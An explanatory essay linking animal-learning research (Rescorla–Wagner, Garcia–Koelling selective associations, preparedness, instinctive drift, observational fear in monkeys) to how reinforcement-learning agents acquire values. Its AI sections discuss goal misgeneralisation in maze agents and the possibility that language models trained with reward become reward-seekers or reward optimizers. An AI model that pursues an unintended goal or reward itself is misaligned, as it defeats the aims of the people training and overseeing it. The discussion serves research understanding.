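# How Built-in Learning Biases Shape the Values an Agent Acquires

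## What reward settles and what it leaves open

Animals, people and many artificial systems learn from reward, becoming more likely to repeat actions that turn out well. What they come to care about depends partly on the reward and partly on the learner. Psychologists have studied the learner's part since the 1960s, mainly by testing which cues an animal easily links to food, pain or illness and which it hardly links. Machine learning researchers encountered the same question later, when agents that had mastered one goal competently pursued a different one in new surroundings.

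Suppose a designer puts an artificial agent in a maze containing a single object, a red cross, and rewards the agent for reaching it. The walls change between attempts, but the object is always a red cross. With practice, the agent learns to head straight for it. The agent may be pursuing red things, crosses, or only things that are both, and its score is the same in each case. Brown and Young (2026) built mazes of this kind in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. To find out what their agents had learned to pursue, they had to place two objects in each maze, such as a red ring and a blue cross, and count how often the agent reached each one first.

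A *value* is something an agent pursues or avoids consistently across situations, including situations outside its training. *Reward* is the signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour while the agent learns. In Brown and Young's mazes, the agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. The value is whatever makes the agent go towards the ring or the blue cross after training, when neither is the object it trained on.

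The reward rules out a great deal. An agent that wanders or hugs the walls loses points, and training removes those habits. But the reward doesn't determine whether the agent learns to value red things or crosses. This is *underdetermination*, which means that several different values would earn the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this idea as goal-environment ambiguity. A policy is a rule that takes what an agent has observed and yields its next action. Training is ambiguous between two goals, U and U′, if in every training environment the policies that do best by U are exactly the policies that do best by U′. If U is reaching red things and U′ is reaching crosses, every maze that contains only a red cross meets this condition. Adding one maze that also contains a red ring breaks it, because going to the ring achieves U but not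 U′.

The same paper proves that training under such ambiguity can lead to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The proof does not predict which of the matching goals an agent will end up with. Predicting that requires looking at the learner. A *learning bias*, or inductive bias, is a learner's tendency to reach one solution rather than another when both fit its experience equally well. Such a bias is not in itself a defect, because a learner without any would have no basis for choosing between the red ring and the blue cross.

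### Conditioning, and the assumption that all cues are equal

Psychologists distinguish two basic conditioning procedures. In classical conditioning, an experimenter presents a neutral cue, such as a tone, shortly before something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock, regardless of what the animal does. The animal comes to respond to the cue before the outcome arrives. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's own action, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a pellet. The maze agent's situation is instrumental. Most of the theory comes from the classical procedure. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) explains that this is because the experimenter can control when each learning episode happens, whereas in instrumental conditioning the timing depends on when the animal acts.

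For much of the twentieth century, learning theorists looked for laws in which cues were interchangeable, and so were rewards. Weiss and Panlilio (2015), in *Hedonics and the “Selective Associations” Biological Constraint on Learning*, call this the equipotentiality assumption. *Pavlov and the equivalence of associability in classical conditioning* gives a more careful version: apart from differences in intensity, and given the right timing, any stimulus can become a signal for any effective outcome as easily as any other stimulus can. Later writers attributed the doctrine to Ivan Pavlov, the founder of the classical procedure, though it is unclear whether he held it. If equipotentiality were true, the learner would contribute little, and one could predict an animal's acquired likes and fears from the experimenter's schedule and the intensity of the stimuli.

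The psychologist Martin Seligman attacked the assumption in 1970, and Seligman (1980) later described the dinner that had started his doubts in *This Week's Citation Classic*. In 1966 he ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise and began to vomit about six hours later. From then on the sauce tasted foul to him, but he developed no aversion to the steak or the white plates. The aversion to the sauce persisted even after he learned that a stomach flu was going around, and he still had it thirteen years later. Within weeks of the dinner, John Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment in which rats also associated illness with a taste, but not with the light and noise that had accompanied it. Seligman proposed that evolution prepares a species to learn some associations, leaves it unprepared for others, and makes it resistant to learning still others. The term for this degree of readiness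 is *preparedness*.

One dinner is weak evidence, and a defender of equipotentiality could easily reply that perhaps the sauce simply had the strongest flavour on the table. A precise rule for how a strong cue affects a weak one helps show what that reply can and cannot explain.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published such a rule in 1972. It gives the change in a cue's associative value on a single trial, a trial being one presentation of the cue followed by the outcome or by its absence:

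$$\Delta V_X = \alpha_X \,\beta\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V)$$

Here V_X is the associative value of cue X, which is how strongly the cue leads the animal to expect the outcome. (This is narrower than a value in the general sense, which has to appear across situations.) The cue's *salience*, α_X, is how fast it gains influence in learning, whatever outcome follows it. The learning rate β depends on the outcome, and both α_X and β lie between 0 and 1. The outcome is λ, usually 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present on the trial, so the bracketed term is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the cues led the animal to expect.

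In earlier theories, as Pearce and Bouton explain, the change in a cue's strength depended on the gap between the outcome and that cue's own strength, as though no other cue were present. Rescorla and Wagner's rule was new because it used the gap between the outcome and the summed strength of all the cues on a trial. The cues share this one error, so any strength one cue gains leaves less for the others to gain.

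In this example, a light has a salience of 0.4 and a tone has a salience of 0.1. They always appear together, and food always follows. Both start with an associative strength of zero. λ is 1, and β is also 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

| Trial | Prediction error | Light after the trial | Tone after the trial | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
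| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.9375 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

On every trial the light gains four times as much value as the tone, because the same error drives both updates and the light is four times as salient. Learning stops when the two values add up to 1, which leaves the light with 0.8 and the tone with 0.2. A smaller β would slow learning without changing the split. Food followed the two cues equally often and after the same delay, so nothing in the reward favoured the light. The tone is not a poor signal either, since its value would have reached 1 if it had been trained alone, only more slowly.

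Psychologists call this *overshadowing*, and Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, illustrate it with the same pair, a salient light and a weaker tone. In a related effect, *blocking*, a new cue fails to gain value because an older cue already predicts the outcome. Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking in the 1960s by giving rats a shock after one cue until they had learned the connection, then adding a second cue and continuing with the same shock. The rats learned very little about the second cue. The rule gives the same result for the light and tone. If the tone is trained alone for 44 trials, its value reaches 0.99. When the light is then added, an error of only 0.01 remains for the two to share, so the light ends with a value below 0.01 even though it is four times as salient. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* attributes overshadowing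 to the formula's separate salience terms and blocking to its shared error.

After trial 44, the animal cared only about the tone, even though the light and the tone were equally rewarded. The tone's advantage came entirely from earlier experience, and the animal's built-in bias favoured lights over sounds. An observer who saw only these later trials would naturally but wrongly guess that the animal had a built-in bias towards sounds.

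A reward's effect depends on what the learner already expects, so further rewards can even lower a cue's value. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* describes one such case, the overexpectation effect. An experimenter trains two cues separately until each has a value of about 1, then presents them together with the usual single reward. The animal expects 2 but gets 1, so the error is minus 1 and both values fall.

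The rule has known failures. If an experimenter repeatedly presents a cue with nothing after it, animals are later slow to learn that it predicts food, an effect called latent inhibition. Under the rule, animals should learn nothing in that first phase, because they expect nothing after the cue and nothing comes. Sosa and Treviño (2026) argue in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* that salience (α) also changes with experience. They cite work in which untrained rats reared up towards a light bulb when it came on, or touched it with their snouts. The rats did this less after the light had repeatedly come on with no consequence, and more after it had come to signal food.

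Another gap in the rule matters more for the origin of values. The rule gives one number to the cue (α) and another to the outcome (β), but none to the pair. If the light is four times as salient as the tone when food follows, it is also four times as salient when shock follows, and it takes 0.8 of the value both times. The rule therefore keeps equipotentiality, in the form that allows for intensity. In a *selective association*, animals learn a cue readily with one kind of outcome and poorly with another. Garcia and Koelling's rats relied on taste when illness followed and on light and noise when shock followed, and no choice of α and β can reverse which cue is stronger in this way. The rule can accommodate the explanation that a sauce tasted strong, but a reversal between outcomes has to come from something in the learner that the rule leaves out.

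### Networks, training stages and what counts as built in

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard setup, in which an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over an episode. In this field, "value" means the total reward an agent can expect from a given point onwards, which may be quite different from the agent's values in the ordinary sense.

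The policy usually sits in a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that improves the score. Siegel and Allan point out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule for animal learning is mathematically the same as the delta rule, an early method for adjusting network weights. *Learning to predict* derives the rule as gradient descent, meaning repeated small steps that shrink the squared prediction error. The resemblance weakens when it comes to cues. Rescorla and Wagner's theory starts from a list of them, but a deep network forms its own features from pixels or text, so nobody can look up its saliences in advance.

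Brown and Young list the stages of training a large language model. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This produces a *base model*, which the later stages build on. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a narrower purpose, often on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program ran or a sum is right, or from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences to score the first model's outputs.

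People use "built in" for four different things. One is *architecture*, the fixed structure of the learning system, including the way it encodes its inputs. Hessel and colleagues describe the usual preparation of Atari video games for learning agents, which shrinks each image from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84 and turns it grey. An agent trained on the red cross with that input could never come to value red as such, because it could not distinguish a red cross from a blue one of the same brightness.

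The *learning rule* is the procedure that turns experience into changes in the learner. It includes the reinforcement learning algorithm and the optimizer, which computes each adjustment to the weights. Hessel and colleagues examine the common technique of clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the adjustments to a manageable size. If all the rewards in a game are larger than 1, clipping in the learning rule makes a prize of 500 count the same as a prize of 5, so the agent learns to collect prizes often, regardless of their size, even though the game's designer assigned larger rewards to some than to others.

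The *starting point* is the learner's state before the reward stage under study, such as a set of random weights or a pretrained model. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the chance events of a training run, typically the initial weights and the situations the agent meets. Its effects are easy to mistake for a bias. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that changing only the seed could change which object a maze agent preferred. This demonstrates underdetermination, because the same reward produced different values. A bias is a tendency that persists across many seeds, so it cannot be identified from a single trained agent.

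Pretraining fits awkwardly among these. Evolution gave Garcia's rats their readiness to blame a taste for illness before they were born, whereas a base model learns its leanings from text, through a process with its own architecture, learning rule and seed. Those leanings work like an inborn bias only in relation to the reward stage, which comes after they were learned. The observer who arrived at trial 44 also came in after earlier learning. Whether a leaning counts as the learner's own or as the product of earlier training depends on the chosen starting point, and anyone who measures the learner's share has to state it.

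### Reward as a force on the agent

Reward shapes an agent, but the agent need never come to want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes this shaping by saying that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If the agent in the puzzle of the red cross wanted reward, and neither red nor crosses, the puzzle would be solved. Textbooks encourage this answer by defining reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. Turner argues that it confuses what the training process does with what the trained agent wants.

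The argument depends on what is happening in an agent when a reward arrives. Turner's example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the shop is nearby," "it will be fun to see them," and "the slice is in front of me." It strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was having one. The same applies to an agent that earns reward by putting trash away in a blue room. People readily imagine that it will learn to seek reward but not that it will learn to seek blue walls, even though blue walls were also present at every success.

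One objection is that training selects for agents that score highly. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with a high score. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced creatures that mostly want other things, so we cannot infer an agent's aim from the standard that selected it. The comparison does not show how often the two differ in trained networks, and the essay contains no experiments that measure this.

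Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. *Reward-seeking* is a looser term for choosing actions because the agent expects them to score well in training or evaluation. Turner's essay does not claim that either is impossible. Its argument covers policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more likely, and Turner is less sure how much the choice of algorithm matters elsewhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to compute the action with the highest expected reward, is a reward maximizer by construction. Turner also allows that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since these would be useful in every task, while narrower habits would help with only some. The essay does not analyse pretraining, an omission that matters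 more now because a language model reads about reward long before its first reinforcement learning run. It may therefore already have the thoughts that Turner expected to be missing, and training could strengthen them. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022.

Reward can still override the learner's biases entirely if experience is varied enough. Suppose the training with the light and the tone also included trials in which the light appears alone and no food comes. The two values must still add up to 1, but the light's value must now be 0, so the tone's value becomes 1. The light's greater salience only delays this result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same idea to artificial agents by training them on "distinguishing" levels, in which the intended goal and its rivals call for different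 behaviour. The method assumes that designers can train on such levels and that the reward favours the intended goal in them. Either assumption can fail in practice, because all the levels available before release may be ambiguous, and reward functions tend to go wrong in exactly the unusual cases that would tell the goals apart.

Turner's argument reveals another limit of varied training levels. A level with a red ring can separate the goal of reaching red things from the goal of reaching crosses, because going to the ring earns nothing. But no level can separate the intended goal from the goal of getting reward, because an agent that successfully pursues reward earns the maximum available on every level.

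## Rats that link taste to illness and sound to shock

The best-known evidence that a cue can be easy to link to one outcome but not another came from radiation research. In the early 1950s, John Garcia was studying how radiation affected the health and behaviour of rats at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco. The rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, but drank normally from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) describes how he tested this by giving rats saccharin-sweetened water during exposure. After a single pairing, they avoided saccharin for more than a month. They seldom avoided the compartment where they had received the radiation.

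A defender of equipotentiality could reply, as with Seligman's sauce, that the taste was more noticeable than the walls of a box. To test this, Garcia needed a second kind of punishment.

### The bright, noisy water experiment

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a flashing light and a clicking noise with each lick. Some rats then became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that upsets the stomach. Others received a shock to the feet. After several such trials, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. In one test, the water was sweet and licking produced no light or noise. In the other, the water was unflavoured, but each lick set off the light and noise.

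The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water much more than the bright, noisy water. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, praises the design for having the rats produce both kinds of cue by licking. Animals usually take in a taste by their own action, whereas lights and sounds simply happen to them, and this design ensured that the difference could not explain the result.

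Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it had too many treatments and others too few. The team repeated the experiment with hungry rats, using the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues. Shock made the rats avoid a pellet size but not a taste, and illness made them avoid a taste but not a size.

### What the crossing rules out

Which cue the rats avoided more depended on the punishment. Differences in cue salience and punishment strength can't explain this reversal, even together. If the sweet taste were just more salient than the light and noise, the rats would have avoided it more with both punishments. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did.

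A line of algebra shows why the Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this reversal. Both cues start at zero and always appear together, so they share the same prediction error and the same β, and dividing one update by the other cancels both:

$$\frac{\Delta V_{\text{taste}}}{\Delta V_{\text{light}}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{taste}}\,\beta\,(\lambda - \sum V)}{\alpha_{\text{light}}\,\beta\,(\lambda - \sum V)} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{taste}}}{\alpha_{\text{light}}}$$

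The outcome terms, β and λ, have disappeared, so replacing illness with shock can change only how fast the rat learns and how much it learns in total.

One repair is to give each pair of cue and outcome its own number. If that number is 0.4 for taste with illness and for light with shock, and 0.1 for the other two pairs, taste ends with 0.8 of the value when illness follows and 0.2 when shock follows. The calculation is the same one that earlier divided the value between a light and a tone. But the repaired rule needs many more numbers. With ten cues and five outcomes, it needs fifty for the pairs alone, while the original rule needs fifteen. Experimenters also can't test a cue with food and use the result to predict how readily animals will learn to link it to pain.

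A selective association therefore depends on both the cue and the outcome, whereas salience is a property of the cue alone. Domjan points out that the experiment revealed as much about shock as about illness, though people usually retell it as a discovery about taste and illness. Rats were as poor at linking the taste to shock as they were at linking the light and noise to illness.

### Learning across a delay of hours

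In the same year, Garcia, Koelling and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin also reported that rats learned to avoid saccharin even when they were injected with apomorphine, a drug that causes nausea, 75 minutes after drinking it. Learning theorists had assumed that conditioning works best when less than a second separates the cue from the outcome, according to *Inter- and Intra-sensory Modality Stimulus Scaling* (Pounds, 1981). Later experiments produced aversions with delays of up to twelve hours, though aversions weaken as the delay grows. Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream* quotes a specialist in delayed reward who said the findings were "no more likely than birdshit in a cuckoo clock".

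Rats' ability to link a taste to an illness that comes much later may be connected to their tendency to link taste to illness and sound to shock. Between a meal and an illness, a rat sees and hears many things that it could associate with the illness instead of the taste. The psychologist Samuel Revusky argued that long delays do little harm to this particular kind of learning because rats hardly associate those sights and sounds with illness. The taste therefore has little competition unless the rat eats something else in the meantime.

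Domjan considers the delay less of a problem for general theories of learning than the crossed result. Nobody has found learning over gaps of four to six hours outside taste aversion, so a theorist can treat it as an exception. The crossed result is harder to dismiss because half of it involves lights, noises and shocks, which are standard in conditioning experiments.

### Objections and further experiments

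The 1966 experiment had no control groups. Every rat received the cues followed by a punishment, so the results could not show how much an untrained rat would have drunk, or what the punishment alone would have done. The second gap is more serious, because a rat that has recently been ill may be wary of any unfamiliar taste, even one that never preceded an illness. Psychologists call this kind of effect sensitisation or pseudoconditioning, and it can occur without the rat associating the cue with the outcome. The learning theorist M. E. Bitterman made this criticism in *Science* in 1975. Garcia had little patience with it, and said "I am sick of pseudoconditioning" to an audience of psychologists.

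Domjan sided with Garcia at first, but took the criticism seriously after reading a 1976 review by Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland. They suggested that illness might make rats more sensitive to tastes, and shock might make them more sensitive to lights and sounds. This sensitisation would lead rats to avoid tastes after illness and lights and sounds after shock, even without selective association.

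Van Miller and Domjan found this selective sensitisation in rats. Rats tested right after a shock were more reactive to lights and noises but not to a taste. Rats tested 35 minutes after a lithium injection were more reactive to a taste but not to lights and noises. These effects were gone five minutes after the shock and six hours after the lithium.

A punishment on one trial of the original experiment could still have distorted the results by briefly changing what the rats noticed on the next. Miller and Domjan therefore cut the training to a single pairing of cue and punishment. Following a suggestion by Rescorla and Holland, they also gave every trained rat both punishments, a day apart, but only the first followed the cue.

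| Cue on day 1 | Punishment right after the cue | Punishment on day 2 | Response to the cue on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Shock | Illness | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light | Illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Sweet taste | Illness | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Sweet taste | Shock | Illness | No sign of learning |

Two more groups received harmless salt-water injections on both days for comparison. By the time of the test, all four trained groups had experienced one shock and one illness. Any lasting sensitisation should have affected them alike, but the crossed pattern was as clear as before, which makes this better evidence for selective association than the famous experiment.

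Miller also considered whether the rats had learned all four associations but their refusal to drink revealed only two. He delivered saccharin directly into the rats' mouths through a tube, played them pulses of noise, and recorded their reactions. Rats trained with shock froze when they heard the noise. Rats trained with illness gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins when they tasted the saccharin. The shock-trained rats did not freeze at the taste, and the illness-trained rats did not show their reactions to the noise, so there was no sign of a hidden association.

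An objection about timing is harder to answer completely. A taste lingers while a flash is over at once, and illness comes on slowly while a shock is sudden, so rats may learn more easily when the cue and the outcome have similar timing. This explanation looks weak for illness, since an aftertaste would have to last for hours to explain learning over such long delays. It is more plausible for shock. Other experimenters have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, though Domjan notes that they used very different conditions. It is therefore safer to call the pairing of taste and shock poorly learned than unlearnable.

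A cue's location may matter as well as its timing. Taste is part of the food, whereas a light is usually somewhere else. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that after illness rats avoided the look of the food itself more than the look of the food bin or the chamber. Rats may therefore seem bad at linking visual cues to illness partly because experimenters put those cues away from the food. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because in Garcia's pellet experiment size was as much a part of the food as taste, and the ill rats still ignored the size.

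The objection that matters most for the origin of values is that rats may have learned this bias from earlier experience. By adulthood, a rat has eaten many meals. Tastes have regularly come before feelings in its gut, while sights and sounds have more often come before events outside its body. In 1974 the psychologist Thomas Testa proposed that rats might have learned from this history which kinds of cue go with which kinds of outcome. Past learning would then explain the bias, just as it explains the advantage of a tone that an animal already knows over a brighter light that arrives later.

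Domjan and colleagues tested this with young rats that had little prior experience. They first used five-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears had not yet opened, so they replaced light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard under the pups' feet. Some pups tasted saccharin and others lay on the cardboard, and the experimenters paired each experience with either a lithium injection, which causes illness, or a shock. They then measured how much saccharin the pups swallowed and how long they stayed on cardboard when they could move to towelling instead. Pups that had been made ill avoided the saccharin but not the cardboard, while pups that had been shocked avoided the cardboard but not the saccharin. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found similar results in one-day-old pups.

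Testa's explanation would now require the relevant experience to occur in the womb or during the first day of life, and Domjan reasonably thinks a genetic explanation is more plausible. The results from the pups also complicate Revusky's idea. One-day-old rats learned to avoid saccharin when the injection came immediately, but not when it came 30 or 90 minutes later. They already had the selective association but could not yet learn across a delay, which apparently requires a form of memory that develops later.

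All this rests on a small set of experiments. Researchers have published about three thousand reports on taste aversion, but Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies of the complete crossed effect, five of them from his own laboratory. The experiments are well controlled, but few independent groups have tested the effect.

### Quail, hawks and pigeons

If evolution gave rats this bias, animals that find food in other ways should have different ones. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon, William Dragoin and Paul Kral compared rats with quail, reasoning that birds have better eyesight than rats and a poorer sense of taste. They gave both species water that was sour, blue or both, and within half an hour injected them with a drug that causes stomach illness. The rats learned to avoid only the sour taste. The quail formed a strong aversion to the blue colour and a weaker one to the taste. In quail that drank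 water that was both blue and sour, the colour overshadowed the taste.

The reward signal was the same for both species, so the difference came from the animals. Because Wilcoxon and colleagues used illness as the only punishment, they could not tell whether quail selectively associate colour with illness or find colour more salient than taste whatever the outcome. To show a selective association, they would also have needed a group of quail that received shocks.

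Later studies of birds gave mixed results. Gaston (1980) found that ten-day-old chicks that fell ill after drinking a coloured sugar solution avoided the colour but not the taste. Hawks that fell ill after eating black mice flavoured with quinine relied more on the flavour, although the flavour also helped them learn about the colour. In one study, quail formed strong taste aversions and weak colour aversions, the reverse of Wilcoxon's result. Studies of pigeons gave conflicting results.

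Pounds suspected that differences in cue strength were responsible, since one laboratory's blue water might be vivid and another's barely tinted. Drug doses varied too. To compare colour and taste on one scale, Pounds measured how much each solution reduced pigeons' drinking when they first encountered it, before any illness. Pigeons then learned aversions of about the same strength to red, salty and sour water that had reduced their drinking equally. Stronger colours and stronger flavours both produced stronger aversions. The equal-cue assumption therefore held fairly well for pigeons once the cues were properly measured, and the early contrast between rats and birds in general looks too simple. The species comparison supports a difference between rats and the particular quail that Wilcoxon tested, under the conditions of that experiment.

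### Preparedness and the charge of circularity

In a 1970 paper, Seligman placed associations on a continuum according to how much training they need. An animal learns prepared associations after one or a few pairings, unprepared ones after more, and contraprepared ones only after a great many pairings or not at all. For a rat, the association between taste and illness is near the prepared end, and the one between taste and shock is much further toward the contraprepared end. Seligman also suggested that the laws of learning might vary along the continuum, with different mechanisms in different parts of it.

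Pounds criticized the theory as circular. If the only sign that an association is prepared is that the animal learns it quickly, then preparedness can't explain why the animal learns it quickly. According to Pounds, researchers could answer this criticism by using an animal's senses, diet and natural surroundings to predict which associations it will learn easily, before running the experiment.

By that standard, the record with birds is poor. Wilcoxon and colleagues made a prediction in advance, and their experiment with quail confirmed it. But hawks, which hunt by sight, turned out to rely on taste. Garcia and a colleague then suggested that the visual bias might be limited to quail and perhaps other seed-eating birds, but pigeons, which also eat seeds, gave mixed results. Each adjustment came after the data. The experiments on newborn rats were a better test because they checked a risky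 prediction that followed from an inherited bias but not from learned experience.

General theories of learning survived these findings better than the early excitement suggested. Taste aversions fade if the taste repeatedly comes without illness, spread to similar tastes, and grow with the intensity of the taste and of the illness. They are harder to form if the taste is already familiar, and one taste can overshadow another. All of this is also true of learning about tones and shocks. In a 1979 review, the psychologist A. W. Logue concluded that taste aversion differs from other learning in degree and not in kind, but conceded that where a difference in kind begins is debatable. Theorists could therefore keep a common learning process in which cues compete and errors drive change, but they had to give up the assumption that any cue can be swapped for any other without affecting the result.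 By 1980 Seligman was complaining that most psychologists who cited his paper gave only "lip service" to evolution and continued their research as before.

### The Brelands' raccoons and pigs

The cues in Garcia's experiment predicted punishment equally well, and the rats' bias determined which one they learned to avoid. Earlier observations suggest that an animal's own tendencies can also prevail when reward clearly favours a different behaviour. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes how some of that training went wrong.

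The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box in return for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing was never rewarded and delayed the food, but it got worse with time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

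Their pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first a pig did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months it began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually one pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. The same thing happened with pig after pig.

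The Brelands noticed that these were the ways each species handles food. Pigs root in the ground for food, and raccoons rub and wash their prey, which can remove a crayfish's shell. The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for the gradual shift of trained behaviour towards instinctive behaviour, even when this delays or prevents the reward. They blamed three hidden assumptions in the theory they had learned: that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that animals can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well.

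Instinctive drift is not a learning bias in the strict sense, because the pig's two ways of moving a coin did not earn equal rewards. Carrying the coin brought food sooner, and the pig had learned to carry it before drifting to the other way.

Classical conditioning may explain this. The pig's coins regularly came before food, so the pig may have come to see them as signals for food and treat them like food. The same rewards would then have taught the pig two conflicting responses to the coins. Greater hunger would strengthen the rooting, as the Brelands saw. The idea also fits their chickens, which had learned to pull a loop that made a toy bat hit a ball, and got food if the ball went far enough. A cage had always kept the chickens from touching the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage, the birds chased the ball and pecked at it.

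These are trainers' reports, not controlled experiments. The Brelands picked their examples from a larger number of failures and gave few figures. In another display, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About a fifth of the birds dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor, so most did learn the task. Domjan also notes that none of this work had a convincing crossed design. The Brelands' paper describes no pigs that carried coins for a reward other than food, so it can't show whether pigs root at wooden coins in general or only at coins that lead to food.

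## Learned fear in monkeys and learning bias bred into fruit flies

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild usually have an intense fear of snakes. Most monkeys raised in a laboratory do not, but they quickly acquire one if they watch a wild-reared monkey panic at a snake. In the 1980s the psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook used this to test preparedness in an animal much closer to humans than a rat. In their experiments, the sight of a frightened monkey took the place of the electric shock. It upset the monkeys that were watching, and they could then learn to fear whatever seemed to have caused the panic. The laboratory monkeys had never encountered a snake or a flower, so they could not have learned beforehand which was dangerous.

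### Monkeys and edited videos

To compare how monkeys learn to fear snakes and flowers by watching another monkey, Cook and Mineka (1989) needed a model monkey that was equally frightened of both. Monkeys don't normally panic at flowers, and earlier work in the same laboratory had found that observers acquired more fear from more frightened models. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, they solved this problem by editing videos. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake with a smaller toy snake in one version and with silk flowers in the other. Both versions therefore showed the same grimaces, retreats and refusals to reach for food.

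To measure fear, the experimenters placed an object in a clear plastic box with food on the ledge behind it, so the monkey had to reach over the object to get the food. They timed the reach, up to a limit of 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as clutching the cage or looking away. Before seeing any videos, the monkeys reached quickly over both toy snakes and flowers, so they had no inborn fear of either.

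The first experiment used 22 monkeys in two groups, whose sizes Cook and Mineka don't report. Each monkey watched two videos in each of twelve sessions over three or four weeks. Each video had six one-minute scenes of another monkey, the model, showing fear, for a total of 144 minutes across all sessions. Between these were short scenes in which the model reached calmly over wooden blocks. In the second experiment, 20 monkeys watched videos that each showed a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, with the model frightened of one and calm with the other.

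| Model seemed to fear | Model stayed calm with | Observers feared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Toy snakes | Wooden blocks | Toy snakes |
| Flowers | Wooden blocks | Nothing |
| Toy crocodile | Toy rabbit and wooden blocks | Toy crocodile |
| Toy rabbit | Toy crocodile and wooden blocks | Nothing |

The monkeys in the last row saw the crocodile and just as much panic as the others, but they did not become afraid of the crocodile. This helps to answer the objection that seeing panic about anything might make a monkey nervous of reptiles, which is similar to the objection Rescorla and Holland raised about rats. The answer isn't quite complete, because in an earlier experiment with edited videos, 13 monkeys watched a model panic at flowers and stay calm with snakes, and two of them came to fear the snakes.

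Salience is also an unlikely explanation, because the flowers were brightly coloured and the toy snakes were dull, at least to human eyes. When Cook and Mineka used the same filmed objects as signals for food in another experiment, monkeys learned about equally fast from snakes and from flowers. The snakes therefore had an advantage with fear but not with food, as a selective association predicts. This evidence is weaker than the crossed result in rats, because flowers never did better than snakes with any outcome, and the food task was very different from the fear test.

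The edited videos may also be flawed, because all the panic in them was originally a reaction to a snake. If monkeys react to snakes in a distinctive way, the observers may have noticed that the panic fit a toy snake better than a flower. The second experiment doesn't remove this problem, since Cook and Mineka say that snakes and crocodiles provoke similar fear behaviour. A video of a monkey that had learned through shocks to fear a rabbit would be a better test.

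It is also uncertain whether the new fear was general or lasting enough to count as a value. It carried over from the screen to real toys, but when Cook and Mineka tested the first group of monkeys in a different apparatus, some results fell just short of statistical significance. The final test came only two to five days after the last video, although monkeys in earlier experiments had kept a fear of snakes for three months.

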